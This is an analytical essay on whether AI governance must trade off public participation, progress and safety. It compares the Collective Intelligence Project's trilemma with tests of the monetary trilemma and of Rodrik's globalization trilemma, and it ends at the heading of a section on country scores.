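# Are the tradeoffs between public participation, rapid progress and safety in AI binding?

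## The claim that AI governance must give up participation, progress or safety

AI governance is the work of deciding how people build, release and use artificial intelligence, through laws, technical standards, company policies or public bodies. Most people who do this work want progress, safety and participation. Progress means more capable AI systems and benefits that reach people. Safety means preventing harms that range from everyday injuries to catastrophes. Participation means giving the public a say, so that a few companies and officials don't decide the technology's future on their own.

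Participation, progress and safety seem to conflict. Safety tests and public hearings take time that a company could spend on a better model. Giving everyone a powerful model also gives it to criminals. Some people go further and conclude that a society has to give up at least one of the three. That would make the choice a trilemma, in which one can fully have any two of three goals together, but not all three. The best-known example is the monetary trilemma in economics, which holds that a country cannot fully have a fixed exchange rate, free capital movement and its own interest-rate policy at once.

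### The transformative technology trilemma

The version that names participation, progress and safety comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology. Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang launched the project in early 2023 with a whitepaper on AI and other "transformative technologies", meaning advances very likely to alter society, such as birth control, air travel and the Internet. They define progress as "advancing technological capabilities", participation as "enabling public input and self-determination", and safety as "avoiding disproportionate risks".

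They then describe three ways of getting the balance wrong. One is capitalist acceleration, which relies on markets and the profit motive and gives up safety for progress. They picture many venture-funded startups building artificial general intelligence and optimizing for growth. They credit this path with decentralized decisions and with investment in advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but point out that a startup could use CRISPR to edit pathogens.

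Authoritarian technocracy gives up participation for safety by letting only a few trusted companies or states develop dangerous technology. The authors' examples are the Chinese Communist Party's response to Covid and the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as a case for total global surveillance. Shared stagnation gives up progress for participation. The authors' examples are calls for degrowth and, more contentiously, recent European Union policy on regulation and antitrust. They like its emphasis on shared power but say it sacrifices investment in nuclear power, public health and medicines.

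The whitepaper attributes the trilemma to rival camps, which it says "implicitly or explicitly assume" the need for significant tradeoffs, and it proposes a "fourth path" that includes participation, progress and safety. Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* likewise says that current approaches "assume significant trade-offs", while "collective flourishing requires all three". Neither text denies that tradeoffs exist. The whitepaper says that "when trade-offs must be made", they should be decided on the basis of material outcomes and good information about what people want. Siddarth would also have the public help settle conflicts between safety and innovation.

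The whitepaper argues that people have assumed the tradeoffs without checking them. That is plausible, but the whitepaper doesn't check them either. It concedes that many promising mechanisms for collective decisions lack the data to show how well they work in different settings. The people behind it were also raising support for an organization whose purpose is to find the fourth path, which is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere. Their launch post for the Collective Intelligence Project calls the trilemma a companion to "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Someone who takes that idea seriously will doubt that "progress" is a single quantity.

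Each failure mode also keeps a "basic" amount of the third good. Capitalist acceleration keeps basic participation, because people can still choose what to buy and invest in. Technocracy keeps basic progress, and stagnation keeps basic safety. The table of contents in the Collective Intelligence Project's PDF mistakenly describes technocracy as sacrificing participation for *progress* while maintaining basic safety. In the heading of the passage itself, both in the PDF and on the website, technocracy sacrifices participation for *safety*.

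The misprint is probably left over from a draft, but it describes a real possibility. One of three goods can be sacrificed for another in six ways, and the whitepaper covers three of them. The other three are arguably more familiar from AI policy: slowing AI development to make it safer (progress for safety), publishing powerful models despite the risk of misuse (safety for participation), and overriding local objections to build data centers quickly (participation for progress).

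The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the policy researcher Daniel Privitera argued in a 2023 essay for TIME, *How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy*, that no one has to choose among the same three goods. Their position is blunter than the whitepaper's. They also separate democratic oversight of AI from open access to it. On their view, a public can have a real say over a powerful system without everyone being free to download it. Much of the apparent conflict between participation and safety depends on treating oversight and open access as the same thing.

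### Other trilemmas with other corners

"The AI trilemma" has no settled meaning. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Sebastian Elbaum used the phrase as the title of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Council dates to February 13, 2026. Introducing the Council's June 2026 podcast conversation, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Mallaby lists the goals of American policymakers as staying ahead of China, quelling an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. A minute later the interviewer, Dan Kurtz-Phelan, combines competition with China and innovation into one goal and adds preventing a national security catastrophe.

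Participation is missing from both lists. The public appears as a source of trouble, and Mallaby's remedies are mostly financial: investment accounts that hold shares in AI companies, insurance against lost wages, and a shift of taxes from labor to capital. All of these could be adopted without giving the public any say over AI.

In *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato describes a trilemma closer to the whitepaper's concerns, between democratic accountability, public control of strategic infrastructure, and the pace of development a country needs to stay competitive. In Fortunato's account, China gives up accountability, the United States gives up public control, and Europe risks giving up competitiveness. The philosopher Mathias Risse describes a similar trilemma in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human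 Rights*, between governance reach (the practical power to enforce rules on AI developers), technological power and commitment to human rights. Risse finds that China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two of these.

Both writers are describing three existing governments, and that none of them achieves all three goals is weak evidence that no government could. Risse accepts that all three conditions "can, in principle, be satisfied together", but keeps the word trilemma because the present arrangement is fairly stable and smaller countries have to position themselves among the three blocs. Fortunato argues that the tradeoff comes from political choices rather than from the technology itself. The cases also don't fit a strict trilemma very well. In Fortunato's own account, the American model also suffers from an accountability deficit, so the United States falls short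 on two of the three goals. In a strict trilemma, any two goals can be achieved together, so a country that falls short on two would be giving up one of them unnecessarily.

Only one of these rivals comes with a mathematical argument. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of model outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the developers train the language model towards outputs that score well. The paper's three corners are these:

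- Representativeness: the trained system's estimate of how much people value its behavior lies within some error ε of the true average across the population.
- Tractability: the data and computation that training needs grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, and not exponentially.
- Robustness: with probability of at least 1 − δ, the behavior stays above a minimum standard under attacks, corrupted data and changed conditions.

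Sahoo and colleagues argue that for a global population, keeping ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 requires on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions along which the context of a request can vary. When d is 50, that is about 10^15 operations, and each further dimension doubles the number. They say developers avoid this computation by giving up representativeness, collecting a few thousand judgments from people of similar background when global coverage would take tens of millions.

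This result doesn't carry over easily to AI governance, although its corners resemble public input, progress and safety. Representativeness, as the paper defines it, concerns an average, which can be estimated from a sample. For one fixed model, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, a random sample of fewer than 20,000 people would normally put the estimate within 0.01 of the truth, however large the population. The exponential term comes from demanding a guarantee across every combination of circumstances. Sahoo and colleagues themselves list ways to relax that demand, such as working from about thirty human-rights values, or testing a hundred realistic scenarios instead of 2^100 possible ones. Their result limits how close one training method can come to perfection. Whether citizens can have a say in how a government licenses AI is a different problem, since holding a vote doesn't require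 an exponential amount of computation.

### Two things called participation

The whitepaper defines participation as public input and self-determination but doesn't use the word consistently. Under capitalist acceleration, participation means buying and investing. In its account of technocracy, the whitepaper says supporters believe collective participation is both "too dangerous" and "too slow". These are objections to different things, since the danger comes from who holds the tools and the slowness comes from meetings and votes.

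Participation can mean public input or access. *Public input* means that ordinary people have a say in decisions about a technology, through votes, hearings, assemblies, surveys or seats on a board. *Access* means that many people can use, modify or build the technology themselves.

AI researchers who write about "democratizing" the field usually mean access. For *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), one author read excerpts with democratization as an explicit theme and recorded what the writers wanted to democratize, how, and why. In 59% of the papers, the writers didn't say how this would happen, and in 75% they stated no goal. When they did state one, it was mainly to widen access and use, particularly for people without expertise.

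*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) draws a finer distinction, between democratizing AI's use, development, profits and governance. Only the last is public input, because it concerns influence over decisions, while the others concern access. Siddarth co-wrote the paper, so this distinction comes partly from the same person as the trilemma, even though the whitepaper blurs the distinction.

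Public input into AI and public access to it can move in opposite directions. Suppose a citizens' assembly votes to restrict a hazardous AI system to licensed users. This increases public input but reduces access, so whether "participation" has increased depends on which one the word means. Seger and colleagues suggest AI for drug discovery as a likely candidate for such a restriction. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running the tool, and someone could easily use it to find new toxins. A licensed group could run it while everyone who needs the resulting medicines gets them. Seger and colleagues put the public's decision ahead of wide access in a case like this, and they suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

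There are several reasons to expect that input and access trade off differently against the other two goods.

The obvious drawback of public input for progress is delay. Seger and colleagues themselves describe large-scale public participation as often cumbersome and costly. Wider access to AI mostly speeds progress, because more people can contribute. They quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wanted "hundreds of millions or billions of people" to be able to build with AI, compared with the hundreds of thousands at most that technology companies employ.

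How public input affects safety depends on what people decide and how well they understand the issue, and a later vote can reverse a bad decision. Access gives a capability directly to people, including outside researchers who may find flaws the developer missed and people who intend harm. Access is also hard to undo. A company can close an online service, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

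People may also not want maximum speed, which complicates the tradeoff between participation and progress. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), a citizens' assembly representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. If such an assembly chose to slow down, AI capabilities would grow more slowly, but it would be odd to count the whole difference against participation, since the participants wanted to slow down. The months taken up by the assembly itself would count. A study that only compares the speed of projects with and without public input will not separate the time spent on consultation from the slowdown that people chose.

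People can disagree about access to AI even when they share the same goals. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez observe that people who all want innovation, democratic accountability and less catastrophic risk still reach very different conclusions about the way forward. The paper rejects the choice between power concentrated in a few companies and powerful open models with inadequate oversight. That may be right, but rejecting the choice does not show that a third option works. If people with the same goals reach different conclusions, at least part of their dispute must be about facts, chiefly how much of one goal they would have to give up to get more of another.

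### Frontier, binding and slack

A made-up case can introduce the terms economists use for that kind of question. A company wants to release a new model, but must first build it, test it for hazards, and consult the public on how it should behave. Each job takes ten days to do in full, and the staff can do only one at a time.

If the release is thirty-five days away, the company can finish all three jobs with five days left over. Those five days are *slack*, the room left when a constraint does not bind, so moving the deadline by a day would change nothing. If the release is twenty days away, the deadline is *binding*, because an extra day would let the company do more of some job. The company can do two jobs in full and skip the third, or divide the time ten, five and five, but an extra day of testing takes a day from building or consulting. The plans that use all twenty days form the *frontier*,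 the set of best achievable combinations, where more of one good requires less of another.

A company with twenty days faces a true trilemma because it can have any two goods in full but not all three. Capitalist acceleration, one of the whitepaper's failure modes, has full progress, basic participation and little safety. That might translate as ten days of building, five of consulting and none of testing, which leaves five days the company could use for testing without cutting back on anything else. The day counts are invented, but the pattern of one good in plenty, one at a basic level and one sacrificed comes from the whitepaper. Under a strict trilemma, sacrificing one good should leave room for the other two in full. So either the camps are wasting something or the constraint they face isn't a strict trilemma.

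If the release is again thirty-five days away, the company has plenty of time, but building and testing may both need a computing cluster that it can rent for only fifteen days. Building and testing then conflict, and cancelling the consultation would not ease the conflict. This is a pairwise tradeoff. A company could face three of these at once, with a separate bottleneck for each pair of goods. That would look much like a trilemma, but the remedies would differ. Postponing the release would help the company with the tight deadline but not the one with too little cluster time.

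Doing one job might also help with another, which the day counts leave out. If the consultation reveals a hazard early, it could save more days of rebuilding than it took. Seger and colleagues report a similar argument for access, that developers who release a tool widely learn how people use and misuse it and can then improve both its performance and its safeguards.

Claims that there is slack are common in current AI policy. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research organization LawAI argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their expertise, sources of information and legal powers, so that they can act well if they need to. They expect the burden on AI companies and the effect on innovation to be negligible. Their claim covers a particular set of policies, and LawAI's announcement of the essay grants that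 security and innovation are "sometimes in tension". The strategy would cost taxpayers money, and Winter and Bullock would accept a great deal of spending. In the example, this is like the company loosening the tradeoff between safety and progress by spending money on a second team, so that testing no longer takes days away from building.

Evidence can, in principle, distinguish a trilemma from a set of pairwise tradeoffs. If the trilemma is real, a government that allows its people no say over AI should find it easy to have both rapid progress and safety, since it has already given up participation. If that government still has to choose between progress and safety, then those two goals conflict with each other, and excluding the public has not resolved the conflict. Once participation is split into input and access, there are five pairs to examine: input and progress, access and progress,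 input and safety, access and safety, and progress and safety. Any of these tradeoffs could bind even if the others do not.

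## How economists tested the monetary trilemma

Economists have tested the monetary trilemma in two ways. Some worked out what the theory predicts about a country's interest rate and checked whether the rate behaved that way. Others scored countries on all three goals and checked whether the scores added up to a constant. Scoring is the more natural method to copy for participation, progress and safety in AI, but it is a much weaker test, for reasons that aren't specific to monetary policy.

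### How a fixed exchange rate ties down the interest rate

Suppose a small country fixes its currency, the crown, at ten to the dollar and lets anyone move money in or out. The American interest rate is 5%. The country is in a slump, and its central bank wants a 2% rate to encourage borrowing and spending.

An investor can now borrow 1,000 crowns at 2%, change them into 100 dollars and lend the dollars at 5%. A year later the investor has 105 dollars, changes them back into 1,050 crowns at the same fixed rate, repays 1,020 and keeps 30. Other investors can do the same with larger sums, so everyone who can borrow crowns will want to sell them for dollars. To hold the price at ten crowns per dollar, the central bank has to supply those dollars from its reserves of foreign currency.

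As the reserves run down, the central bank has to give something up. If it raises its rate to 5%, the profit disappears, but the bank loses the interest-rate policy it wanted. If it forbids people to send money abroad, it can keep the 2% rate and the peg (the fixed exchange rate) but loses free capital movement. If it stops supplying dollars, the crown falls and the peg ends.

If the crown floats, the country can keep its 2% rate. Suppose everyone expects the crown to trade at 10 to the dollar in a year. Sellers immediately push it down to about 10.29. They stop there because anyone who buys dollars at 10.29 and sells them a year later at 10 loses nearly 3% on the exchange, which cancels the extra interest earned on dollars.

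Economists call the general condition interest parity. In the form used in Shambaugh's *The Effect of Fixed Exchange Rates on Monetary Policy* (2004), it reads:

home rate = base rate + expected rise in the price of the base currency + risk premium

The base country is the one whose currency the home country pegs to, or would peg to if it pegged. The risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding the riskier asset. If everyone believes the peg will hold, the expected rise in the exchange rate is zero. If the risk premium also doesn't change, the home interest rate has to move one for one with the base country's rate.

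The same equation shows when the constraint loosens or tightens. If investors see a one-in-ten chance that the dollar will jump 20% against the crown, the expected rise is 2%, so the home rate has to be 7% when the base rate is 5%. If investors doubt a peg, a country can therefore end up with a higher interest rate than the country it is copying.

Many pegs also let the exchange rate move a little, which gives the home country some freedom to set its own interest rate. Shambaugh gives the example of a currency in the middle of a band of plus or minus 2%. If the base country's interest rate rises by two percentage points, the currency can fall immediately to the bottom of its band. Investors then expect it to recover by 2% over the year, so the one-year home rate can stay where it was. On three-month loans, an expected move across the whole band would in theory permit a gap of 17 percentage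 points between the annualized home and base rates, though Shambaugh doubts that anyone would expect such a move if the peg were credible. The freedom is also temporary, because a currency at the bottom of its band cannot fall further.

### Do pegged countries follow the base country?

Interest parity predicts that when the base country's interest rate changes, rates will change by the same amount in countries that peg to its currency and have open capital markets, while rates in countries with floating currencies need not respond. This prediction could easily have turned out false.

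Shambaugh tested the trilemma on more than a hundred developing and industrial countries between 1973 and 2000. Governments don't always describe their exchange rate policies accurately, so Shambaugh looked at the exchange rates themselves. A country counted as pegged in a given year if its official rate stayed within a ±2% band against the base currency, allowing for a single realignment. By this rule, a little over half of the 4,338 country-years were pegged. The classification differed from what governments had declared to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in only about 12% of cases.

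The test itself is a simple regression on yearly changes:

change in home rate = a + B × (change in base rate) + error

If home rates follow the base rate perfectly, B is 1. The fit, R², is the share of the variation in home rates that changes in the base rate account for. A conference draft of the paper gives these estimates:

| Countries compared | Pegged | Not pegged |
|---|---|---|
| All with interest rate data | B = 0.46, R² = 0.19 | B = 0.27, R² = 0.01 |
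| Leaving out rates that stayed constant for years | B = 0.59, R² = 0.26 | B = 0.28, R² = 0.01 |
| Open capital markets, by a stricter measure, in about a quarter of the sample | B = 0.94, R² = 0.49 | B = 0.47, R² = 0.04 |

In the top row, pegged countries' interest rates followed the base country's more closely than other countries' rates did, but they moved on average by less than half a point for each one-point change in the base country's rate. The rows below help explain why the effect was modest. Some governments set interest rates by decree and left them unchanged for years, so those rates couldn't reflect market pressure. Many pegged countries also had capital controls, and the theory doesn't predict that such countries have to follow the base country. When Shambaugh narrowed the sample to countries where the mechanism should operate, the estimate for pegged countries came close to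 1. Because the estimate approached the predicted value as the theory's conditions were met, it is better evidence than a large estimate in a mixed sample would have been.

Shambaugh also estimated the effects of pegs and capital controls together. In a typical developing country with capital controls and no peg, the interest rate moved by only about 0.1 points for each one-point change in the base rate. Adding a peg raised the response to about 0.5 points, and then removing the controls raised it to about 0.8. For an industrial country with a peg and no controls, the response was close to 1.

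Interest rates could instead move together because economies suffer the same shocks. When oil prices jump, for example, central banks everywhere may raise rates without copying each other. Shambaugh controlled for worldwide shocks in each year and for how much a country trades with its base country, and the effect of pegging stayed in the same range. Countries may still peg to economies that already move with their own, which trade figures capture only in part. The estimates for the 1990s alone are similar in size, but too imprecise for Shambaugh to say with confidence that pegged countries followed more closely in that decade.

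Earlier work had suggested the opposite. Calvo and Reinhart had shown that many governments with officially floating currencies hold them fairly steady, which they called "fear of floating". Frankel and colleagues had found that interest rates seemed to follow foreign rates in full even in countries with floating currencies. If that were right, a country would give up no monetary independence by pegging its currency, because it had none while floating.

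Shambaugh's main objection was that Frankel and colleagues' main regressions compared the levels of interest rates rather than their changes. Interest rates drift for years at a time, and two series that drift independently will often look closely related. When Shambaugh recreated the regressions, they had an R² of around 0.7 and a diagnostic statistic low enough to suggest that the relationship was spurious. Using yearly changes removes most of that risk but gives a much lower R².

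Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor (2005), in *The Trilemma in History*, extended the comparison of interest rates to more than 130 years, partly to address the suggestion that central banks had considerable freedom even under the gold standard. Their earlier paper, *Monetary Sovereignty, Exchange Rates, and Capital Controls* (2004), covers the years between the world wars and reports strong support for the logic of the trilemma. Before 1914, governments had kept both fixed exchange rates and free capital movement. As more citizens gained political influence and demanded management of the domestic economy, governments had to give up one of the two.

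Di Giovanni and Shambaugh also found evidence in economic growth. High interest rates in the major industrial countries reduce growth elsewhere, mainly in countries with fixed exchange rates. They compared several ways this could happen, including lower trade, and judged the effect on domestic interest rates the most likely. These countries face the crown's predicament on a larger scale, because they have to accept a high interest rate when they need a low one.

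### Adding up three scores

Real governments rarely choose all or nothing. They manage their currencies loosely, or open some financial markets and not others. To deal with this, Aizenman, Chinn and Ito (2008), in *Assessing the Emerging Global Financial Architecture*, gave each country a yearly score between 0 and 1 on each of the three goals:

- Monetary independence is 1 − (r + 1)/2, where r is the correlation over the year between monthly interest rates at home and in the base country.
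- Exchange rate stability is 0.01/(0.01 + SD), where SD is the standard deviation of the monthly changes in the exchange rate. This is the formula in their later articles. The 2008 version also took account of how far the currency moved over the whole year.
- Financial openness combines four kinds of restriction that the IMF records, including controls on capital transactions and rules that make exporters hand over their foreign earnings.

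A currency that never moves scores 1 for stability, and one whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 1% scores 0.5. A central bank that ignored the base country completely would score only about 0.5 for independence, because the correlation between the two countries' interest rates would be near zero. To score 1, its interest rate would have to move in exactly the opposite direction to the base country's, which is not what independence usually means.

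The scores cover more than 170 countries. Aizenman and colleagues have since brought them up to 2019 or 2020, and other economists can download them. For the 2008 test they used 50 countries from 1970 to 2006, 1,850 observations in all, and estimated this equation:

1 = a × independence + b × stability + c × openness + error

Aizenman and colleagues reasoned that if countries have a fixed total to divide among the three goals, some weighted sum of their three scores should be constant. They set that sum at 1 and estimated separate weights for industrial countries, members of Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism (a system of linked currencies that preceded the euro) and developing countries. The adjusted R² was at least 0.94 in every period, which they took to show that the tradeoff among the three goals is linear.

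They also used the predicted totals to judge when the trilemma was binding, meaning that countries couldn't raise one score without lowering another. They took an average prediction close to 1 to mean that it was binding, and used any shortfall to measure how much room countries had left. By this measure, the trilemma has bound industrial countries since the early 1990s, while developing countries have had some slack since 2000. Aizenman and Ito (2011), in *The "Impossible Trinity," the International Monetary Framework, and the Pacific Rim*, use the same regression and say the scores "empirically proved" the hypothesis.

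The 94% fit proves very little here. R² usually measures how much of the variation around an average a regression explains, but the dependent variable in this regression is always 1, so it has no variation to explain. Because the regression also has no intercept, R² only measures how much closer the predictions come to 1 than a prediction of zero would. A weighted sum of three positive scores can usually get close to 1 whether or not the scores are related.

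The size of the effect can be worked out exactly. Suppose the three scores are independent, so that knowing two of them tells you nothing about the third and no tradeoff exists. With the best-fitting weights and plenty of data,

R² = s/(1 + s)

where s is what you get by dividing the square of each score's mean by its variance and adding up the three results. A score spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so it contributes 1/4 ÷ 1/12 = 3. Three such scores give s = 9 and R² = 0.90. Each weight comes out at 0.6, so all of them are positive, as the tradeoff theory would require.

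If the scores only range from 0.25 to 0.75, each contributes 12 to s, for a total of 36, and R² rises to 0.97, as high as any figure in the 2008 results. R² stays high even if the scores tend to rise and fall together, which is the opposite of a tradeoff. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the narrower range still gives an R² of 0.95.

In the 2008 paper's data, the industrial countries had an average openness score of 0.955 between 1999 and 2006. The square of a score between 0 and 1 is never larger than the score itself, so the R² from using that score alone cannot be lower than its mean. Openness alone therefore guaranteed an R² of at least 0.955 for these countries. As a result, the estimated weights for industrial countries outside the Exchange Rate Mechanism look strange, with 0.952 on openness and 0.001 on exchange rate stability. Taken literally, they mean that a government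 could have had a perfectly stable currency while giving up almost no openness or monetary independence.

The test for "binding" has a related problem. In a regression of this form, the average prediction over the whole period equals the unadjusted R², so it can't exceed 1 whatever the countries do. A dip in the predictions does reflect a real fall in some of the scores, but calling the dip slack assumes that there was a fixed budget.

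Aizenman and colleagues anticipated part of this in a footnote, where they raise the objection that the left-hand side of their regression is a constant. As a check, they regressed independence on the other two scores, converted the results back into the three weights, and got graphs much like the originals. The regression is a sensible test, but the similar graphs aren't evidence of a tradeoff. An ordinary regression's errors average zero, so the converted totals will average 1 even if the three scores are unrelated. The slopes, which the footnote doesn't give, would show whether countries with steadier currencies have less independence at a given level of openness.

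Ito and Kawai (2012), in *New Measures of the Trilemma Hypothesis*, built different scores for about 90 countries and dropped the estimated weights. They checked whether the three scores add up to two, as they should if a country can have two goals in full and none of the third. They first rescaled the scores so that the sum averaged exactly two across all countries and years. They asked whether this made the exercise "tautological", and answered that the sum could still differ from two in a particular year or group of countries. For emerging economies, and for middle- and low-income economies, the sum was statistically indistinguishable from two in more than 85% of the years.

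That answer is correct but limited, because three unrelated scores would pass the same test if their averages held steady over time. The spread of the sums across countries would be more informative. Under a strict tradeoff, every country's sum should be close to two. If the three scores were instead independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then rescaled in the same way, the sums would have a standard deviation of about 0.67.

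Ito and Kawai's results on crises are more interesting. If the trilemma is real, a country can't sustain scores that add up to well over two, and a crisis should eventually force it back. They found such high totals in emerging economies that went on to have inflation crises, and in Thailand before its currency collapsed in 1997. They did not find them before banking or debt crises, or in the other East and Southeast Asian economies hit in 1997. The evidence is mixed, but it does come from testing a prediction that could have failed.

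### Does a floating currency still bring independence?

The most serious challenge to the trilemma is the claim that countries lose their monetary independence whether they peg their currencies or float them. Hélène Rey argued in 2013 and 2015 that American monetary policy affects other economies through a global financial cycle, whatever their exchange rate policy. If she is right, a country with open capital markets can't have an independent monetary policy, and the trilemma becomes a dilemma between openness and independence. Ito and Kawai review the dispute in a 2024 paper, *Monetary and fiscal policy impacts under alternative trilemma regimes*.

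In the crown example, Rey's argument would apply after the crown floats and the central bank has set its 2% rate. Interest parity allows that rate, but businesses in the country may still find credit scarce if foreign lenders pull back whenever American rates rise. So the dispute is partly about whether independence means setting a short-term interest rate or controlling how easily people can borrow. Shambaugh's regressions test only the ability to set a short-term rate.

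Ito and Kawai count many recent studies that support the trilemma, including work by Klein and Shambaugh, and fewer that support the dilemma. Han and Wei argue for what they call a "2.5-lemma", in which the direction of American monetary policy determines which of the two holds. Ito and Kawai themselves think a floating exchange rate still protects a country, but probably less than it used to, because much more capital now crosses borders.

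They also ask the more practical question of whether monetary policy works, and they rebuild the three scores to answer it. A currency now counts as stable if it closely tracks some mix of major currencies, so a country that pegs to a basket of currencies no longer loses points. Openness depends on the foreign assets and debts a country actually has, relative to its output and trade, rather than on its written rules. Independence depends on whether conditions at home and in the world economy explain the country's interest rate better than foreign interest rates do. A central bank therefore no longer has to move its interest rate in the opposite direction from the base country's to get the top score, which was an odd feature of the older index.

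Ito and Kawai then rescale each country's scores in each year so that they add up to two. This lets them place every country inside a triangle whose corners are the three possible pairs of goals. The rescaled scores cannot be used to test whether the sum is constant, because the rescaling makes it constant. Ito and Kawai use the triangle only to sort countries into groups.

Ito and Kawai studied 61 emerging and developing economies from 1971 to 2020 and found that monetary policy could raise economic growth in countries with flexible exchange rates, but not in countries with fixed rates and open financial markets. This is what the trilemma predicts, and it extends the evidence from interest rates to growth, which governments use interest rates to influence. The textbook model behind the trilemma did less well on government spending and taxes. It predicts that these should be especially powerful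 in an open economy with a fixed exchange rate, but Ito and Kawai found no effect on growth there, which they call "somewhat surprising". The trilemma depends only on the model's predictions about monetary policy, which held up.

### Intermediate policies and the cost of reserves

Interest parity predicts what happens at the extremes, but not how much monetary independence a country gains from half-open markets or a loosely managed currency. Aizenman and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify the shape of the tradeoff, and they tested a straight line because it was the simplest. Shambaugh found that pegged countries with capital controls still followed the base country's interest rates more closely than floating countries did, probably because ordinary controls hindered investors without stopping them.

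Under the Bretton Woods system, which lasted from the 1940s to the early 1970s, many countries combined fixed exchange rates with their own monetary policies. The usual explanation is capital controls, but Cömert argues in *From Trilemma to Dilemma* that tight regulation of domestic finance and the wider range of tools central banks had at the time also contributed. If so, governments that brought back capital controls alone would not regain all of their monetary independence.

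Since the 1990s many emerging economies have settled for a moderate amount of each goal. Aizenman (2018), in *A modern reincarnation of Mundell-Fleming's Trilemma*, attributes this to the financial crises of that decade, which also led governments to protect against sudden outflows of money, mainly by building up foreign currency reserves. Developing countries' reserves grew from about 5% of their economic output to about 27%, according to Aizenman and colleagues, and China's grew from about 1% in 1980 to 41% in 2006.

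Reserves let a central bank delay the tradeoff. If the central bank in the crown example has 200 billion dollars and investors want to buy 2 billion a day, it can keep both its peg and its 2% rate for a hundred days. If investors expect the slump to be short, fewer of them may try to buy dollars. Aizenman and Ito found that emerging economies that achieved all three goals to a moderate degree had smaller swings in output. Economies with more lopsided policies had larger swings if their reserves were low, but not if their reserves were high. They cautiously conclude that large reserves may let a country choose from a wider range of policies.

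This room is expensive because reserves mostly sit in safe foreign assets that pay little. When money is flowing in, a central bank that wants a higher interest rate than the base country's has to buy dollars to hold the peg, and then usually sells bonds to soak up the crowns it has created. If it earns 2% on $100 billion of reserves and pays 5% on the matching bonds, the policy costs $3 billion a year. Aizenman and colleagues estimate that an emerging economy needs reserves of about a third of its annual output to cancel the extra instability that comes with a fixed exchange rate. Few have that much. China did, but its efforts to hold its currency steady were already creating inflationary pressure.

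A government can loosen the monetary trilemma for a while if it is willing to pay, and economists can say roughly how much it pays and why because they know the mechanism. Investors who borrow at 2% and lend at 5% enforce the tradeoff, so anything that hinders them, such as a capital control or a movable exchange rate, should weaken it. Shambaugh and others tested these implications and mostly confirmed them. The mechanism and these tests make the claim credible, and it would be just as credible if nobody had regressed the number 1 on three indexes.

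The Collective Intelligence Project's trilemma has no such mechanism behind it so far. A researcher could score every country from 0 to 1 on participation, progress and safety in AI, run the constant-sum regression and report a fit of 90% or more, but the result would look the same whether the three goals conflicted, supported each other or were unrelated. To show that one goal limits another, someone has to identify the equivalent of the investor in the monetary trilemma. That means finding who or what reduces safety when progress speeds up, or slows progress when the public gets a say, and under what conditions that stops happening.

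## How economists tested the tradeoff between globalization, sovereignty and democracy

Economists have also tested a trilemma that includes popular control, which makes it the closest tested parallel to the AI claim. In *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?*, the economist Dani Rodrik (2000) argued that a country can have at most two of three things: full economic integration with the world, the nation-state, and mass politics. He defined a nation-state as a territory with independent powers to make and administer law, and mass politics as a system with an unrestricted vote, a politically active population, and institutions that respond to organized groups. Economists who later tested the trilemma call the three goods globalization, sovereignty and democracy.

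### Three ways to deal with a border

Rodrik's argument starts with how borders raise the cost of trade. Courts may refuse to enforce a contract with a foreigner, and rules on products and taxes differ between countries. If two countries set different limits on lead in paint, a toymaker who wants to sell in both has to run two production lines or meet the stricter limit everywhere. As long as each country's voters can choose their own limit, the two markets won't fully merge.

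The smaller country could copy the larger one's limit and keep it whatever its voters think. Rodrik calls this the golden straitjacket, a phrase from the journalist Thomas Friedman. Elections continue, but parties can differ little on economic policy, because departing from the standard rules would drive away trade and investment. Under global federalism, the two countries would instead elect a common parliament to set one limit for both. People would keep their say, but each country would lose most of its power to make its own laws, much as American states have. The countries could also keep separate limits and accept less trade. Rodrik calls this the Bretton Woods compromise, after the postwar system in which governments cut many trade barriers but could keep tariffs and capital controls.

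This mechanism is looser than the one behind the monetary trilemma. No investor automatically profits when a country sets its own paint limit, so the theory doesn't predict a number that researchers could check, like the one-for-one response of interest rates. The theory also concerns complete integration, and Rodrik thought in 2000 that the world was nowhere near that. In a 2016 exchange with the commentator Martin Sandbu, which Brad DeLong excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, Rodrik wrote that the constraints "really bind" under hyper-globalization, which tries to eliminate every cost of trading across borders. He thought milder globalization leaves countries plenty of space for their own arrangements, so on his account the tradeoff doesn't bind at many levels of integration.

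Sandbu objected that countries exercise self-determination when they negotiate rules together. Rodrik replied that an elected government's consent doesn't make a rule democratically legitimate, since parliaments often vote trade agreements up or down with little discussion. They disagree partly about what democracy is, so anyone who tests the trilemma takes a side when they choose a measure of democracy.

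In 2000, Rodrik bet on global federalism over the next hundred years but thought the straitjacket or a protectionist backlash more likely over the next twenty. The backlash came, with Brexit and Donald Trump's tariffs, but the forecast was hard to get wrong because it allowed two of the three outcomes. A more specific prediction about the eurozone failed, as no country has left the euro. According to a report by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Rodrik expected a partial breakup because he thought democracies could not sustain southern Europe's unemployment for long.

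### Scores for 139 countries

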